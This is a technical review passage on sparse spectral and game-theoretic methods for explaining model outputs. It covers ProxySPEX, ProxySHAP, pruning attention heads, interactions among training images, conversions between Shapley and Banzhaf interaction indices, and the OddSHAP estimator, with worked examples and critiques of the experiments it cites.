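| empty set | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| fails | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| never | – | – | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| never, fails | – | – | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The tree gets two coefficients right. The other two are wrong because it merged two very different scores into one leaf, and later trees would correct this error. Each Fourier coefficient of the ensemble is the sum of the corresponding coefficients of its trees, each multiplied by the fraction that boosting applied to that tree.

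A tree of depth five can have up to 342 coefficients, so 1,000 trees can produce hundreds of thousands of entries, many of them for the same sets. ProxySPEX adds up the entries for each set and keeps only the largest totals. On film reviews and image-caption pairs, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of a much longer list. The analyst can then use regression to refit the weights of the remaining parities to the original outputs.

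### Queries and running time

Butler and colleagues tested budgets of α·n·log₂ n queries, with α from 2 to 8. The table compares these budgets with the number of pairs and the SPEX budget at its usual settings.

| Features n | Pairs | ProxySPEX, α = 2 | ProxySPEX, α = 8 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 173 | 692 | 21,504 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 768 | 3,072 | 27,648 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 1,792 | 7,168 | 31,488 |
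| 256 | 32,640 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 35,328 |
| 512 | 130,816 | 9,216 | 36,864 | 39,168 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19,932 | 79,726 | 43,008 |

The ProxySPEX budget drops below the number of pairs at 18 features for α = 2 and at 110 for α = 8. For SPEX, this happens only at 267 features. But the SPEX budget grows like log n, so at 1,000 features ProxySPEX with α = 8 would use nearly twice as many queries. Its advantage on long inputs depends on a small α being enough, and the four datasets in the main tests have at most 512 features:

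| Dataset | Inputs | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| MS-COCO | 50 | 60–85 image patches and caption words | CLIP-ViT-B/32 |

MS-COCO is a collection of captioned photographs, and CLIP scores how well an image and a text match. The output for each mask was a loss that compares an image and its caption with other images and captions.

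The first version's main text and appendix list different Llama models for HotpotQA and DROP. The table follows the appendix, which is probably right because it describes the complete setup, including 8-bit weights, and matches the earlier SPEX experiments. The later version's appendix lists the same model as the first version's. A separate study of attention heads used the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

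Butler and colleagues report that, across the four datasets, ProxySPEX produced surrogates 20% more faithful than those of single-feature methods, with about a tenth of the queries SPEX needs. Their December 2025 conference poster compares ProxySPEX with SPEX on two datasets. At equal R², ProxySPEX used 8.6 to 12.8 times fewer queries on film reviews and 6.7 to 9.0 times fewer on MS-COCO.

The speedup was smaller, about threefold for film reviews and fivefold for MS-COCO. Fitting the trees also takes time, since the cross-validation grid has 18 combinations of settings, each fitted five times. If SPEX spends nearly all its time on queries, a tenfold cut in queries with only a threefold speedup means that ProxySPEX spends more than twice as long on the computation after the queries as on the queries themselves. DistilBERT is small and fast. For a larger model, queries would take up more of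 the total time, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

A sparse surrogate also makes it possible to search for the features whose removal should change the output most. Butler and colleagues convert the surrogate to ANDs and give each AND a variable y that is 0 or 1. For features 1 and 2, the constraints are

y₁₂ ≤ y₁, y₁₂ ≤ y₂, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + y₁₂

These constraints force y₁₂ to be 1 exactly when the mask keeps both features. The predicted output is then a weighted sum of the variables, so an integer linear program can find its maximum or minimum for a fixed number of removals. According to the poster, removing the features that ProxySPEX selected changed the actual output substantially on film reviews and less on MS-COCO.

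### Isolated parities

A tree chooses each split by how much it reduces the squared error. At the top of the tree, splitting on feature i reduces the mean squared error by F({i})². In the film-review example, that is 0.09 for "never" but only 0.01 for "fails". After a split on "never", though, splitting the branch that keeps "never" on "fails" reduces the error in that branch by

(F({fails}) − F({never, fails}))² = (−0.1 − 0.7)² = 0.64

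The tree therefore finds "fails" through its partner, whereas a shortlist based on single-word coefficients could discard it. The staircase rate is the most relevant of the three measures because a tree needs only one path of visible improvements, and the other subsets can have zero coefficients.

Boosting also helps when the output is a sum of separate parts. A single tree needs 256 leaves to represent eight words with independent effects, but boosting can represent them with eight trees of one split each. A random forest averages trees that each try to predict the whole output, so it gains less from this structure. In tests on film reviews and on synthetic functions with a complete hierarchy, boosted trees were more faithful surrogates than random forests, neural networks or LASSO.

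The trees did poorly on a synthetic function without hierarchy. Butler and colleagues built it from ten randomly chosen sets of five features, giving each set a random Fourier coefficient between −1 and 1 and setting every other coefficient to zero. The function is very sparse, but all coefficients for smaller sets are zero, so the first four splits on a path cannot reduce the true error. A split reduces it only if the path has already split on the other four features in one of the sets. Until then, chance differences in the sample determine the splits.

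The trees are unlikely to isolate one of these sets by chance. With 100 features, the probability that four randomly chosen features all belong to the same one of the ten sets is about 1 in 78,000. An ensemble of 5,000 trees of depth five has 80,000 places where a fifth split could follow, so we would expect about one match. Even at that match, the fifth split would improve the predictions for only one mask in 16.

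SPEX should recover this function easily, because ten coefficients spread over 256 bins rarely collide and the decoder can identify sets of five when all the signs are right. Another model fitted to the same random masks may do no better than the trees, because the task is close to the noisy sparse parity problem.

An analyst can detect a severe failure by computing R² on new masks, since a surrogate that misses all ten parities would have an R² near zero. Missing a single isolated parity with little energy would barely lower R², so the analyst could overlook it.

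### Trees without the Fourier step

Thies and colleagues propose a successor, ProxySHAP, that keeps the trees but replaces the Fourier extraction. It computes any chosen interaction score in one pass over the leaves. The same approach gives individual Fourier coefficients. For a set T, only leaves whose path checks every feature in T contribute:

F(T) = Σ (leaf value) · (−1)^(kept features in T) / 2^(checks on the path)

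In the film-review tree, two leaves contribute to the pair, and their contributions sum to 0.6/4 + 1.0/4 = 0.4, as before. The calculation does not require the full list of coefficients, which can grow about fourfold with each extra level of depth. Thies and colleagues argue that this growth forces ProxySPEX to truncate its results so heavily that it loses accuracy.

Tests on 54 datasets mostly measured the error in Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. ProxySPEX had been the most accurate earlier method at small query budgets, which is independent evidence that boosted trees make good use of few queries. On 200 image-caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features each, ProxySHAP explained CLIP better than ProxySPEX did. Without its optional correction step, ProxySHAP took about a tenth as long as ProxySPEX.

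The benchmark provides less evidence about long prompts, because its film-review task has only 14 words, few enough to run all 16,384 masks. In many of the tabular tasks, the model being explained is a boosted-tree model, which may favour a tree surrogate, as Thies and colleagues acknowledge. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model and on synthetic sums of randomly chosen ANDs. However, each AND contributes Fourier coefficients of equal size to all its subsets, so those sums are strongly hierarchical and do not test the case in which trees fail.

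Regression on a full list of ANDs was competitive with the trees and sometimes more accurate. It is a good alternative for short inputs but becomes impractical for long inputs or high orders.

ProxySHAP's correction step estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them to the result. This removes bias but adds sampling error for every interaction it corrects. Suppose f has a variance of 1, the trees reach an R² of 0.8, and the analyst uses 10,000 fresh random masks to correct Fourier coefficients. Each correction adds an average squared error of 0.2/10,000. Correcting all 4,950 pairs of 100 features adds about 0.1 in total, which is half of the trees' squared error of 0.2.

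Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions of up to k features. On CLIP, it increased computing time without improving the explanations. It also requires a list of interactions to correct, so it can recover an isolated five-feature parity only if the analyst has included those five features on the list as an interaction.

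## Interactions among attention heads and among training examples

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to parts other than inputs, removing attention heads from a language model and images from the training set of an image classifier.

### Pruning heads in Llama

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Butler and colleagues studied three layers at a time, treating the 96 heads as features. They removed a head by setting its output to zero, then multiplied each layer's combined attention output by 32 divided by the number of heads kept in that layer. The value f(S) was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. For each group of layers, they ran 5,000 random masks, which took about 1.7 seconds each and roughly two and a half hours in total on one GPU.

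Butler and colleagues wanted to prune the model while keeping it accurate. They fitted ProxySPEX and a single-head LASSO to the same masks, then searched each surrogate for the best set of heads of a given size. A third method, best-of-N, tried 5,000 random sets of that size and kept the most accurate one. ProxySPEX performed best in all nine comparisons on the 111 questions not used for fitting.

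The poster by Butler and colleagues lists the gains in accuracy, presumably over the better of the other two methods. It also shows how much of the ProxySPEX surrogate's energy comes from single heads and how much from interactions.

| Layers | Gain, 50% of heads kept | Gain, 66% kept | Gain, 83% kept | Energy, single heads | Energy, within a layer | Energy, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
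| 1–3 | 11 points | 2 | 4 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues add that pruning with ProxySPEX can even raise accuracy above that of the full model.

Most of the gains are small for a test of 111 questions. Each question is worth 0.9 points, so the gains range from about one question to 12. If two pruned models disagree on 20 questions, chance alone typically produces a difference of four or five questions, or about four points. Only the 11-point gain is clearly larger than that. All nine results favour ProxySPEX, but they are not independent, because they share the same questions and come from only three sets of masks.

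The 5,000 masks also outnumber the 4,560 pairs of heads. A LASSO on all single heads and pairs would have 4,657 coefficients and would be easy to fit to these data, but the comparison did not include one. The experiment therefore suggests that interactions help with pruning, but it does not show that finding them required a method that avoids listing every possible interaction. Avoiding the full list starts to help with triples, of which there are 142,880.

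Random masks keep about 48 of the 96 heads, and only about one mask in 5,000 keeps more than 65. The surrogate therefore has to extrapolate when it picks the best 80 heads, so the gains of three to five points at that size are encouraging. The energy shares, by contrast, describe a model that has lost half its heads in three consecutive layers. That is far from how the model normally runs, even though the other 29 layers stay intact.

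### Why late heads interact within their layer

In layers 30–32, about 80% of the interaction energy is among attention heads in the same layer, although only a third of all head pairs share a layer. The experimental setup could account for some of this concentration.

The rescaling makes heads in the same layer interact, because removing one head amplifies the others. If all later computation were linear, this alone would put 3% to 4% of the energy into within-layer interactions. That could be nearly half of the 8% in the early layers, but only a small part of the 39% in the late layers.

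Scoring by accuracy also creates interactions. Suppose each head independently pushes the output towards or away from the right answer, and the model is correct whenever more than half push towards it. Single-head terms then hold only about 64% of the energy, because the score jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway point. But the remaining terms have order three or higher, and only 10% of triples lie within one layer. Scoring could therefore explain why single heads account for so little of the energy, but not why the interactions concentrate within layers.

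A simpler explanation is that one of the three late layers has most of the effect, in which case nearly all interactions would lie within that layer. The published shares do not separate the three layers, so they can't rule this out. The shares also describe the fitted trees, and Butler and colleagues report no R² for the head experiments to show how well those trees fit.

A similar pattern appears in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs of six important heads by zeroing both heads in each pair. Zeroing two heads in the first layer together lowered the output by 0.73, while their separate effects summed to 2.24. Other pairs within a layer were also redundant, while heads in different layers had roughly independent effects.

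### What takes the place of a removed head

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares zeroing a head's output with several other ways to remove the head, including mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation, which replaces it with the head's output on another randomly chosen prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

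This can change the spectrum considerably. Suppose two heads each output 2 on average and 3 on the current prompt, and the rest of the model squares their sum.

| Removal | Neither head | One head | Both heads | F of each head | F of the pair | Interaction share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 9 | 36 | −9 | 4.5 | 11% |
| mean | 16 | 25 | 36 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The intact model gives 36 in both cases, but zeroing makes the interaction coefficient nine times as large. Most of that interaction comes from the part of the outputs that is the same for every prompt.

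If resampling draws the two removed heads' outputs from different random prompts, the pair coefficient in this example averages out to the same value as under mean ablation. If it draws both from the same prompt, the coefficient also depends on how the two heads' outputs vary together across prompts.

Experiments confirm that the choice of replacement matters, at least for single components. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared zeroing a component's activations with swapping in activations from a similar prompt. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, swapping the activations of the first layer's feed-forward block disrupted factual recall more than zeroing them did, and moved the block from ninth to first in importance among 24 components.

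The choice of ablation method also matters more when less of the model remains. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when they removed only the components important for a prediction. When only those components remained, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resample ablation. Masks that remove half the heads fall between these extremes, so the choice of method could well affect the Llama results. None of these studies computed the full interaction spectrum of the same heads under two kinds of ablation.

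### Other searches inside models

Few studies have used sparse spectral recovery on a model's internal components. The exceptions are ProxySPEX and the earlier extension of the Goldreich–Levin search to internal representations. Most other recent studies choose a few components and test their combinations directly.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with each of the 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads intact and the rest of the ten mean-ablated, which took 21 minutes on a single CPU. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. A fast Walsh–Hadamard transform of these outputs would give the exact spectrum, but they instead recorded each head's smallest and largest effect across all combinations of the other nine. One head lowered the score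 by 0.24 when none of the other nine was present, but raised it by 0.78 in the most favourable combination.

Such extremes may come from a single unusual subset, and they depend on which heads the study includes. In the ten-head study, four heads that help suppress the wrong name had an average peak synergy about five times their average peak redundancy (0.200 against 0.039). When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, the two averages were almost equal (0.148 against 0.158).

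Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for backup heads on the same task. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backups took over. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much the effect of removing each remaining head grew once the main heads were gone. In a Möbius expansion that starts from the intact model, this change in a head's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with one or more of the main heads.

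With 141 candidates, this takes 284 evaluations, while the sums cover 987 separate interactions. The method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Like one step of group testing, it finds heads that interact with the removed group but doesn't identify which interactions are responsible.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, came closest to measuring a spectrum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active directions, removed random subsets of them, and fitted all single and pair terms by least squares. They did not need sparse recovery because they had 256 masks to fit 137 coefficients.

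In Ma and colleagues' 18 main combinations of model and task, single terms typically left only 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation unexplained. This share usually fell in later layers, for example from 18% to 2% on a copying task in Mistral-7B, but it rose in later layers for the Llama heads. One possible reason is the size of the intervention, since the unexplained share fell in eight of nine cases when they removed only half of each direction's contribution.

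The choice of output may matter too. A separate experiment added combinations of 16 SAE directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Single terms left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39%. These results are much closer to those of the Llama head study, which also used accuracy. But this experiment added directions at many layers rather than removing them at one, so the scoring may not be the whole cause.

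Redundancy can also grow with order. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested eight triples of SAE directions in a model of gene activity. On average, removing two directions had 74% of the effect expected from the sum of their separate effects. For three directions from the same biological pathway, it was 59%. None of the tests found synergy.

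### Groups of training images

In the training-data study, the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The value f(S) was the score that a network trained on the images in S assigned to a test image's correct class, minus its highest score for any other class. Butler and colleagues reused 300,000 existing training runs from the *Datamodels* project, each using a random half of the images, and fitted ProxySPEX to 60 test images, six from each class.

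A search that works without listing every possible interaction is much more useful here than for the attention heads, because there are 1.25 billion pairs of images. The budget is also very small for the number of features. It corresponds to α = 0.38 in the formula α·n·log₂ n, compared with 2 to 8 in the tests on text and captioned images.

Butler and colleagues converted the fitted spectrum to Möbius coefficients and sorted the interactions by sign. Suppose two similar training photographs of dogs each make the network less likely to recognise a horse. If together they lower the horse's score by less than the sum of their separate effects, their coefficient is positive and the pair counts as redundant. If the coefficient is negative, the pair counts as synergistic. The signs are reversed for training images of the same class as the test image.

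The redundant groups often look like near-duplicates, such as several dogs whose outlines resemble that of the horse in the test image. The synergistic groups are harder to judge. In one, a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle jointly affect the score of a test image of a car. Butler and colleagues point out that each vehicle shares some visual trait with the car, but such traits would be easy to find in many groups of vehicles.

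The Möbius coefficients are also an odd choice for this purpose. A pair's coefficient compares a network trained on only those two images with networks trained on one or neither of them. Every network in the data was trained on about 25,000 images, so the coefficient describes a situation far outside the data. It also includes the Fourier coefficients of every larger set that contains the pair, so strong higher-order terms can determine its sign. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that this is why redundant bird images appeared in a supposedly synergistic group. The pair's Fourier coefficient would instead describe the two images' average joint effect when about half of the other images are present.

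They report neither an R² on held-out training runs nor a comparison with single-image datamodels for these 60 images. They also did not retrain the network without the groups they found. Checking on separate data is especially important with 1.25 billion candidate pairs, because even if no pair had a real effect, two or three would have estimated effects more than six standard errors from zero by chance.

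As a first check that needs no new training, an analyst could fit the trees to 200,000 of the existing runs and use the other 100,000 to test the pairs the trees identify. Each of the four combinations of keeping or removing two images would occur in about 25,000 of those test runs, enough to estimate the pair's Fourier coefficient with a standard error of about 0.3% of the score's standard deviation. Butler and colleagues suggest using the interactions to drop redundant images from training sets while keeping synergistic ones. Testing that would require retraining on the reduced sets and on sets with the same number of images removed based on their individual effects, then comparing the results.

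## From recovered coefficients to Shapley values and interaction indices

A recovered spectrum can contain hundreds of coefficients, and most users want a shorter summary, such as one score per word or per pair of words. Game theorists have defined many such scores. The common ones are all weighted sums of Fourier coefficients, so an analyst can compute them from the spectrum without running the model again.

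### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Both values average the change in output when feature i joins a set S that lacks it. The Banzhaf value gives all 2^(n−1) such sets equal weight. The Shapley value puts the features in a random order, adds them one at a time, and averages the change at the moment when i joins:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|!·(n−|S|−1)!/n!] · (f(S with i) − f(S)), over all S without i

These weights give each size of S the same total, so the empty set counts as much as all the sets of any other single size combined. The changes along any order add up to f(all) − f(none), so the Shapley values do too. Banzhaf values usually have a different sum.

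Adding feature i reverses the sign of every parity that involves i and leaves the others unchanged, so

f(S with i) − f(S) = −2 Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), over all T that contain i

When S is equally likely to be any set, the plus and minus signs cancel for every T except {i}, so the Banzhaf value is −2F({i}).

For the Shapley value, the sign depends on how many other members of T come before i in the random order. That number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to |T|−1, and the sign alternates as it grows. If |T| is odd, there is one more plus than minus, and the average sign is 1/|T|. If |T| is even, the signs cancel. This gives

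φ(i) = −2 Σ F(T)/|T|, over all T that contain i and have an odd number of features

This also follows without counting signs. The Shapley values of a set's members sum to the change in its parity between a mask that keeps none of them and one that keeps them all. The members are interchangeable, so their values are equal. For an even-sized set, the parity is +1 in both cases, so each value is zero. For an odd-sized set, the parity goes from +1 to −1, so each value is −2 divided by the size of the set.

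Suppose the only nonzero coefficients are F({1}) = −1, F({1,2}) = 0.5 and F({1,2,3}) = −0.6. The Shapley value of feature 1 is −2 × (−1 − 0.6/3) = 2.4, and features 2 and 3 each get −2 × (−0.6/3) = 0.4. The three values add up to 3.2, which matches f(all) − f(none) = 2.1 − (−1.1). The Banzhaf values are 2, 0 and 0.

Neither value predicts the effect of deleting a feature. Removing feature 1 from the intact input lowers the output by 4.2, from 2.1 to −2.1.

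The summary table in *SPEX* omits the factor −2 from the Shapley formula. Without it, the 2.4 would become −1.2. The appendix where Kang and colleagues derive the conversions includes the factor.

### Scores for pairs and larger sets

For a pair, the joint effect in a context S is the output with both features added, minus the outputs with each one added alone, plus the output with neither. For a set T of t features, the same sign argument gives

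joint effect of T in context S = (−2)^t Σ (−1)^|S∩U| F(U), over all U ⊇ T

Several indices differ only in the contexts they average over. Others are the weights in a fitted sum of ANDs, each over at most ℓ features, where ℓ is the chosen order. In the table, u is the number of features in U, and C(u,ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ of them.

| Index | Value for T | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
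| Möbius coefficient I(T) | (−2)^t Σ F(U), over U ⊇ T | joint effect with every other feature removed |
| Banzhaf interaction | (−2)^t F(T) | joint effect averaged equally over all contexts |
| Shapley interaction | (−2)^t Σ F(U)/(u−t+1), over U ⊇ T with u−t even | average joint effect when T joins a random order as one block |
| Shapley–Taylor, t < ℓ | I(T) | same as the Möbius coefficient |
| Shapley–Taylor, t = ℓ | Σ I(U)/C(u,ℓ), over U ⊇ T | average joint effect in the context of the features that come before every member of T in a random order |
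| Faith-Banzhaf | (−2)^t Σ F(U), over U ⊇ T with u ≤ ℓ | weight of T's AND in the best fit of order ℓ when all masks count equally |
| Faith-Shap | I(T) plus a correction | weight of T's AND in the best fit of order ℓ that favours nearly empty and nearly full masks |

The Faith-Banzhaf formula is simple because parities are orthogonal. The best fit of order ℓ keeps every Fourier coefficient up to that order and drops the rest, and the analyst only has to rewrite the result in ANDs. For Faith-Shap, which must also match f exactly on the empty and full masks, the correction is

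(−1)^(ℓ−t) · t/(ℓ+t) · C(ℓ,t) · Σ I(U)·C(u−1,ℓ)/C(u+ℓ−1,ℓ+t), over U ⊃ T with u > ℓ

For single features, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap of order one both reduce to the Shapley value, and Faith-Banzhaf of order one reduces to the Banzhaf value. In the three-feature example, with ℓ = 2 for the last three columns, the scores are:

| Set | F | Möbius | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap |
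|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | −1 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| {2} | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.6 |
| {3} | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| {1,2} | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 0 | −2.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 0 | −2.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | −0.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | – | – | – |
| Sum | | 3.2 | 8.8 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 | 3.2 |

Only the Möbius, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores add up to f(all) − f(none), so only these can serve as shares of the output.

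The pair {1,2} has a Möbius coefficient of −0.4 and a Banzhaf interaction of +2 because its joint effect depends on feature 3. Without feature 3, the effect is 4 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.4, so the two features are slightly redundant. With feature 3, it is 4 × (0.5 + 0.6) = 4.4, so they strongly reinforce each other. The Möbius coefficient is the effect without feature 3, while the Banzhaf interaction is the average of the two effects. An analyst who calls a pair "redundant" or "synergistic" therefore has to specify which other features are present.

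The relevant number for deletions from an intact prompt is 4.4, which is the pair's OR coefficient up to sign. Butler and colleagues showed that the OR coefficient of a set T is −(−2)^t Σ (−1)^u F(U), summed over all U ⊇ T, where t and u are the sizes of T and U.

Their conversion table also gives the Banzhaf interaction as −2F(T), which is correct only for single features. For the pair {1,2}, this formula gives −1 instead of 2. The derivation in the *SPEX* appendix has the correct factor of (−2)^t.

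### How errors in the spectrum carry over

Suppose the estimated coefficient for one set of five features is off by 0.01. The table shows how much each score changes, again with ℓ = 2 for the last three indices.

| Index | The set of five | Each pair inside it | Each single feature inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.32 | 0 | 0.004 |
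| Shapley–Taylor | – | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | – | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | – | 0 | 0.004 |

The factor of 2^t magnifies errors in the scores of large sets under every index that scores them. Each Möbius coefficient also includes the errors from every larger set that contains its set. Shapley values instead reduce an error, because it is divided among the members of the set.

Omitting a coefficient from the surrogate causes an error equal to that coefficient, so the same factors apply. If the surrogate in the three-feature example omits the triple's coefficient, R² falls to 0.78 and the Shapley values become 2, 0 and 0. The Möbius coefficient of {1,2} rises from −0.4 to 2, which is its Faith-Banzhaf score. Cutting off the spectrum at order ℓ always turns the Möbius coefficients into Faith-Banzhaf scores. If the surrogate omits the pair's coefficient instead, R² is 0.84 and the Shapley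 values do not change.

Querying the model for f(all) and f(none) can reveal some of these errors. The surrogate's Shapley values add up to its own prediction for f(all) − f(none), which the analyst can compare with the real difference. In the first case above, the surrogate gives 2 and the model gives 3.2. A match doesn't prove that the individual values are right, since errors of opposite sign can cancel.

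The error in a Shapley value is harder to judge when many small coefficients are omitted than when one large one is. Morales (2025) proves in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* that this error is at most the square root of the omitted energy times a factor that grows with the number of omitted sets containing the feature. The same argument, applied to masks, allows large errors even when the omitted energy is small. With 100 features, each feature belongs to 4,851 triples. If a surrogate omits all of these triples and their total energy is 0.01, the feature's Shapley value could be off by as much as 4.6. The error is this large only if all the omitted coefficients are equal and have the same sign. With random signs, it would typically be about 0.07.

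Morales removes features differently, by giving each absent feature a random value and averaging the results. Under this method, even-sized sets do contribute to Shapley values. Averaging over an absent feature cancels every term that involves it, so a term survives only if the mask keeps all of its features. As a function of the mask, each term in the model's expansion therefore behaves like an AND of its features, and Shapley values split an AND equally among its features whether their number is odd or even. The odd-only formula applies to the spectrum of f over masks, not to the spectrum of the model over its inputs.

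Shapley values also depend heavily on a few outputs that uniformly random masks almost never include. In the Shapley value of feature i, the outputs with no features, with only i, with everything except i, and with all features each have a weight of 1/n. If every output had an independent error of standard deviation σ, an exact calculation with 20 features would have an error of about 0.1σ for Shapley values and 0.002σ for Banzhaf values. A surrogate fitted to masks that keep about half the features has to extrapolate to those four outputs, so a high R² is better evidence that its Banzhaf values are accurate than that its Shapley values are.

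### One transform for many inputs

A spectrum over masks explains a single input. Gorji and colleagues instead compute a sparse Fourier transform of the model as a function of its binary inputs, and reuse it for every input they explain. They fill in missing features from each row of a background dataset and average the results.

Masking a feature has no effect if the input and the background row agree on it. For a given row, a parity over a set T of the model's inputs therefore acts, up to a fixed sign, like a parity over the features in T on which the input and the row differ. If T has five features and the input and row differ on three, each of those three gets a third of the change, but if they differ on four, every feature gets zero. The resulting Shapley values are exact for the transform used, and computing all n of them takes on the order of n·|D|·k operations, where |D| is the number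 of background rows and k the number of coefficients.

The tests covered three protein datasets and one on tuning graphics-processor code, with between 13 and 236 yes-or-no features. The models were small neural networks for two datasets and tree ensembles for the others. Gorji and colleagues report these results:

- The method was 10 to 10,000 times faster than LinRegShap, a lower-variance version of the standard estimator KernelSHAP.
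- On the neural networks, it was 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLift, which needs access to the network's activations, and also more accurate.
- It was more accurate than FastSHAP, a network trained to output Shapley values directly, in three of four settings.

The speedups appear to cover only the conversion, not the initial transform, which is usually the slowest part. They matter most when there are thousands of inputs to explain. For scale, KernelSHAP took 17.9 seconds to explain 40 inputs with 40 background rows on the graphics-processor data. For tree ensembles, where the transform is exact, the new method gave the same values as TreeSHAP, the standard exact algorithm for trees, and was usually faster. Its speed advantage shrank as the trees grew deeper and produced more coefficients.

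This approach suits biological sequence models because researchers often want to explain one model's predictions for thousands of sequences. In *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2025) also compute a sparse Fourier sketch of the model once, after which each explanation takes almost no additional computation. They applied the method to models that predict how well guide RNAs work, how cells repair cut DNA, and how fit protein variants are, and they report that it produces explanations orders of magnitude faster than existing methods.

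Reusing a transform is much harder for a language model, because the features would have to mean the same thing in every prompt, and "word 12" is a different word each time.

### Estimating only the odd part

KernelSHAP works with a single input and needs no spectrum. It uses the fact that Shapley values are the coefficients of the linear fit that matches f exactly on the empty and full masks and weights every other mask in proportion to 1/(s·(n−s)·C(n,s)), where s is the number of features kept. Fitting to all masks gives the exact Shapley values, but in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of masks.

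Practitioners had noticed that the estimates improve when they query each mask together with its complement, which keeps the features the first one removes. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* explains why. Swapping kept and removed features reverses the sign of odd-sized parities but doesn't change even-sized ones, so half the difference between the two outputs contains only the odd terms. In the three-feature example, the output is 1.1 with only feature 1 and −2.1 with only features 2 and 3. The {1,2} term cancels when we subtract, and half the difference is 1.6, the combined contribution of {1} and {1,2,3}.

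The paper builds an estimator called OddSHAP on this idea:

1. It queries masks in complementary pairs.
2. It fits boosted trees to the outputs and uses ProxySPEX to pick the largest coefficients on odd-sized sets.
3. It refits those terms, together with all single features, using KernelSHAP's weights and constraints, and converts the result with the odd-only formula.

OddSHAP fits one term for every ten queries, so 10,000 queries on 100 features allow 100 single-feature terms and 900 interactions. Unlike a pure surrogate, it converges to the true Shapley values as the number of masks approaches 2^n, even if the interactions chosen using the trees are wrong. This is because a richer weighted fit to f has the same best linear fit as f itself, provided it includes all the single-feature terms. The extra terms therefore cannot change the Shapley values when every mask is in the data.

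The experiments estimated Shapley values for 30 predictions from each of eight models, with about 100 queries per feature. The table gives the mean squared error of these estimates, in millionths. LeverageSHAP is an improved version of KernelSHAP, "trees alone" is ProxySPEX with every Fourier coefficient kept, and RegressionMSR adds a correction for the trees' errors.

| Dataset | Features | LeverageSHAP | Trees alone | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
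|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 14 | 77 | 360 | 31 | 46 |
| Estate | 15 | 340 | 33 | 13 | 0.51 |
| Images (ViT) | 16 | 35 | 46 | 10 | 13 |
| Cancer | 30 | 32 | 420 | 300 | 4.2 |
| IL60 | 60 | 26 | 49 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| CG60 | 60 | 25 | 290 | 76 | 6.2 |
| NHANES | 79 | 620 | 700 | 240 | 58 |
| Crime | 101 | 750,000 | 5,300,000 | 560,000 | 130,000 |

ProxySPEX on its own estimated Shapley values less accurately than the improved KernelSHAP on seven of the eight models. Butler and colleagues had not made this comparison. They left SHAP out of their experiments because of its low R² in the *SPEX* tests, but a method can reach a high R² and still estimate Shapley values poorly. If only Shapley values are needed, it is better to choose the terms with ProxySPEX and then refit their coefficients, as OddSHAP does.

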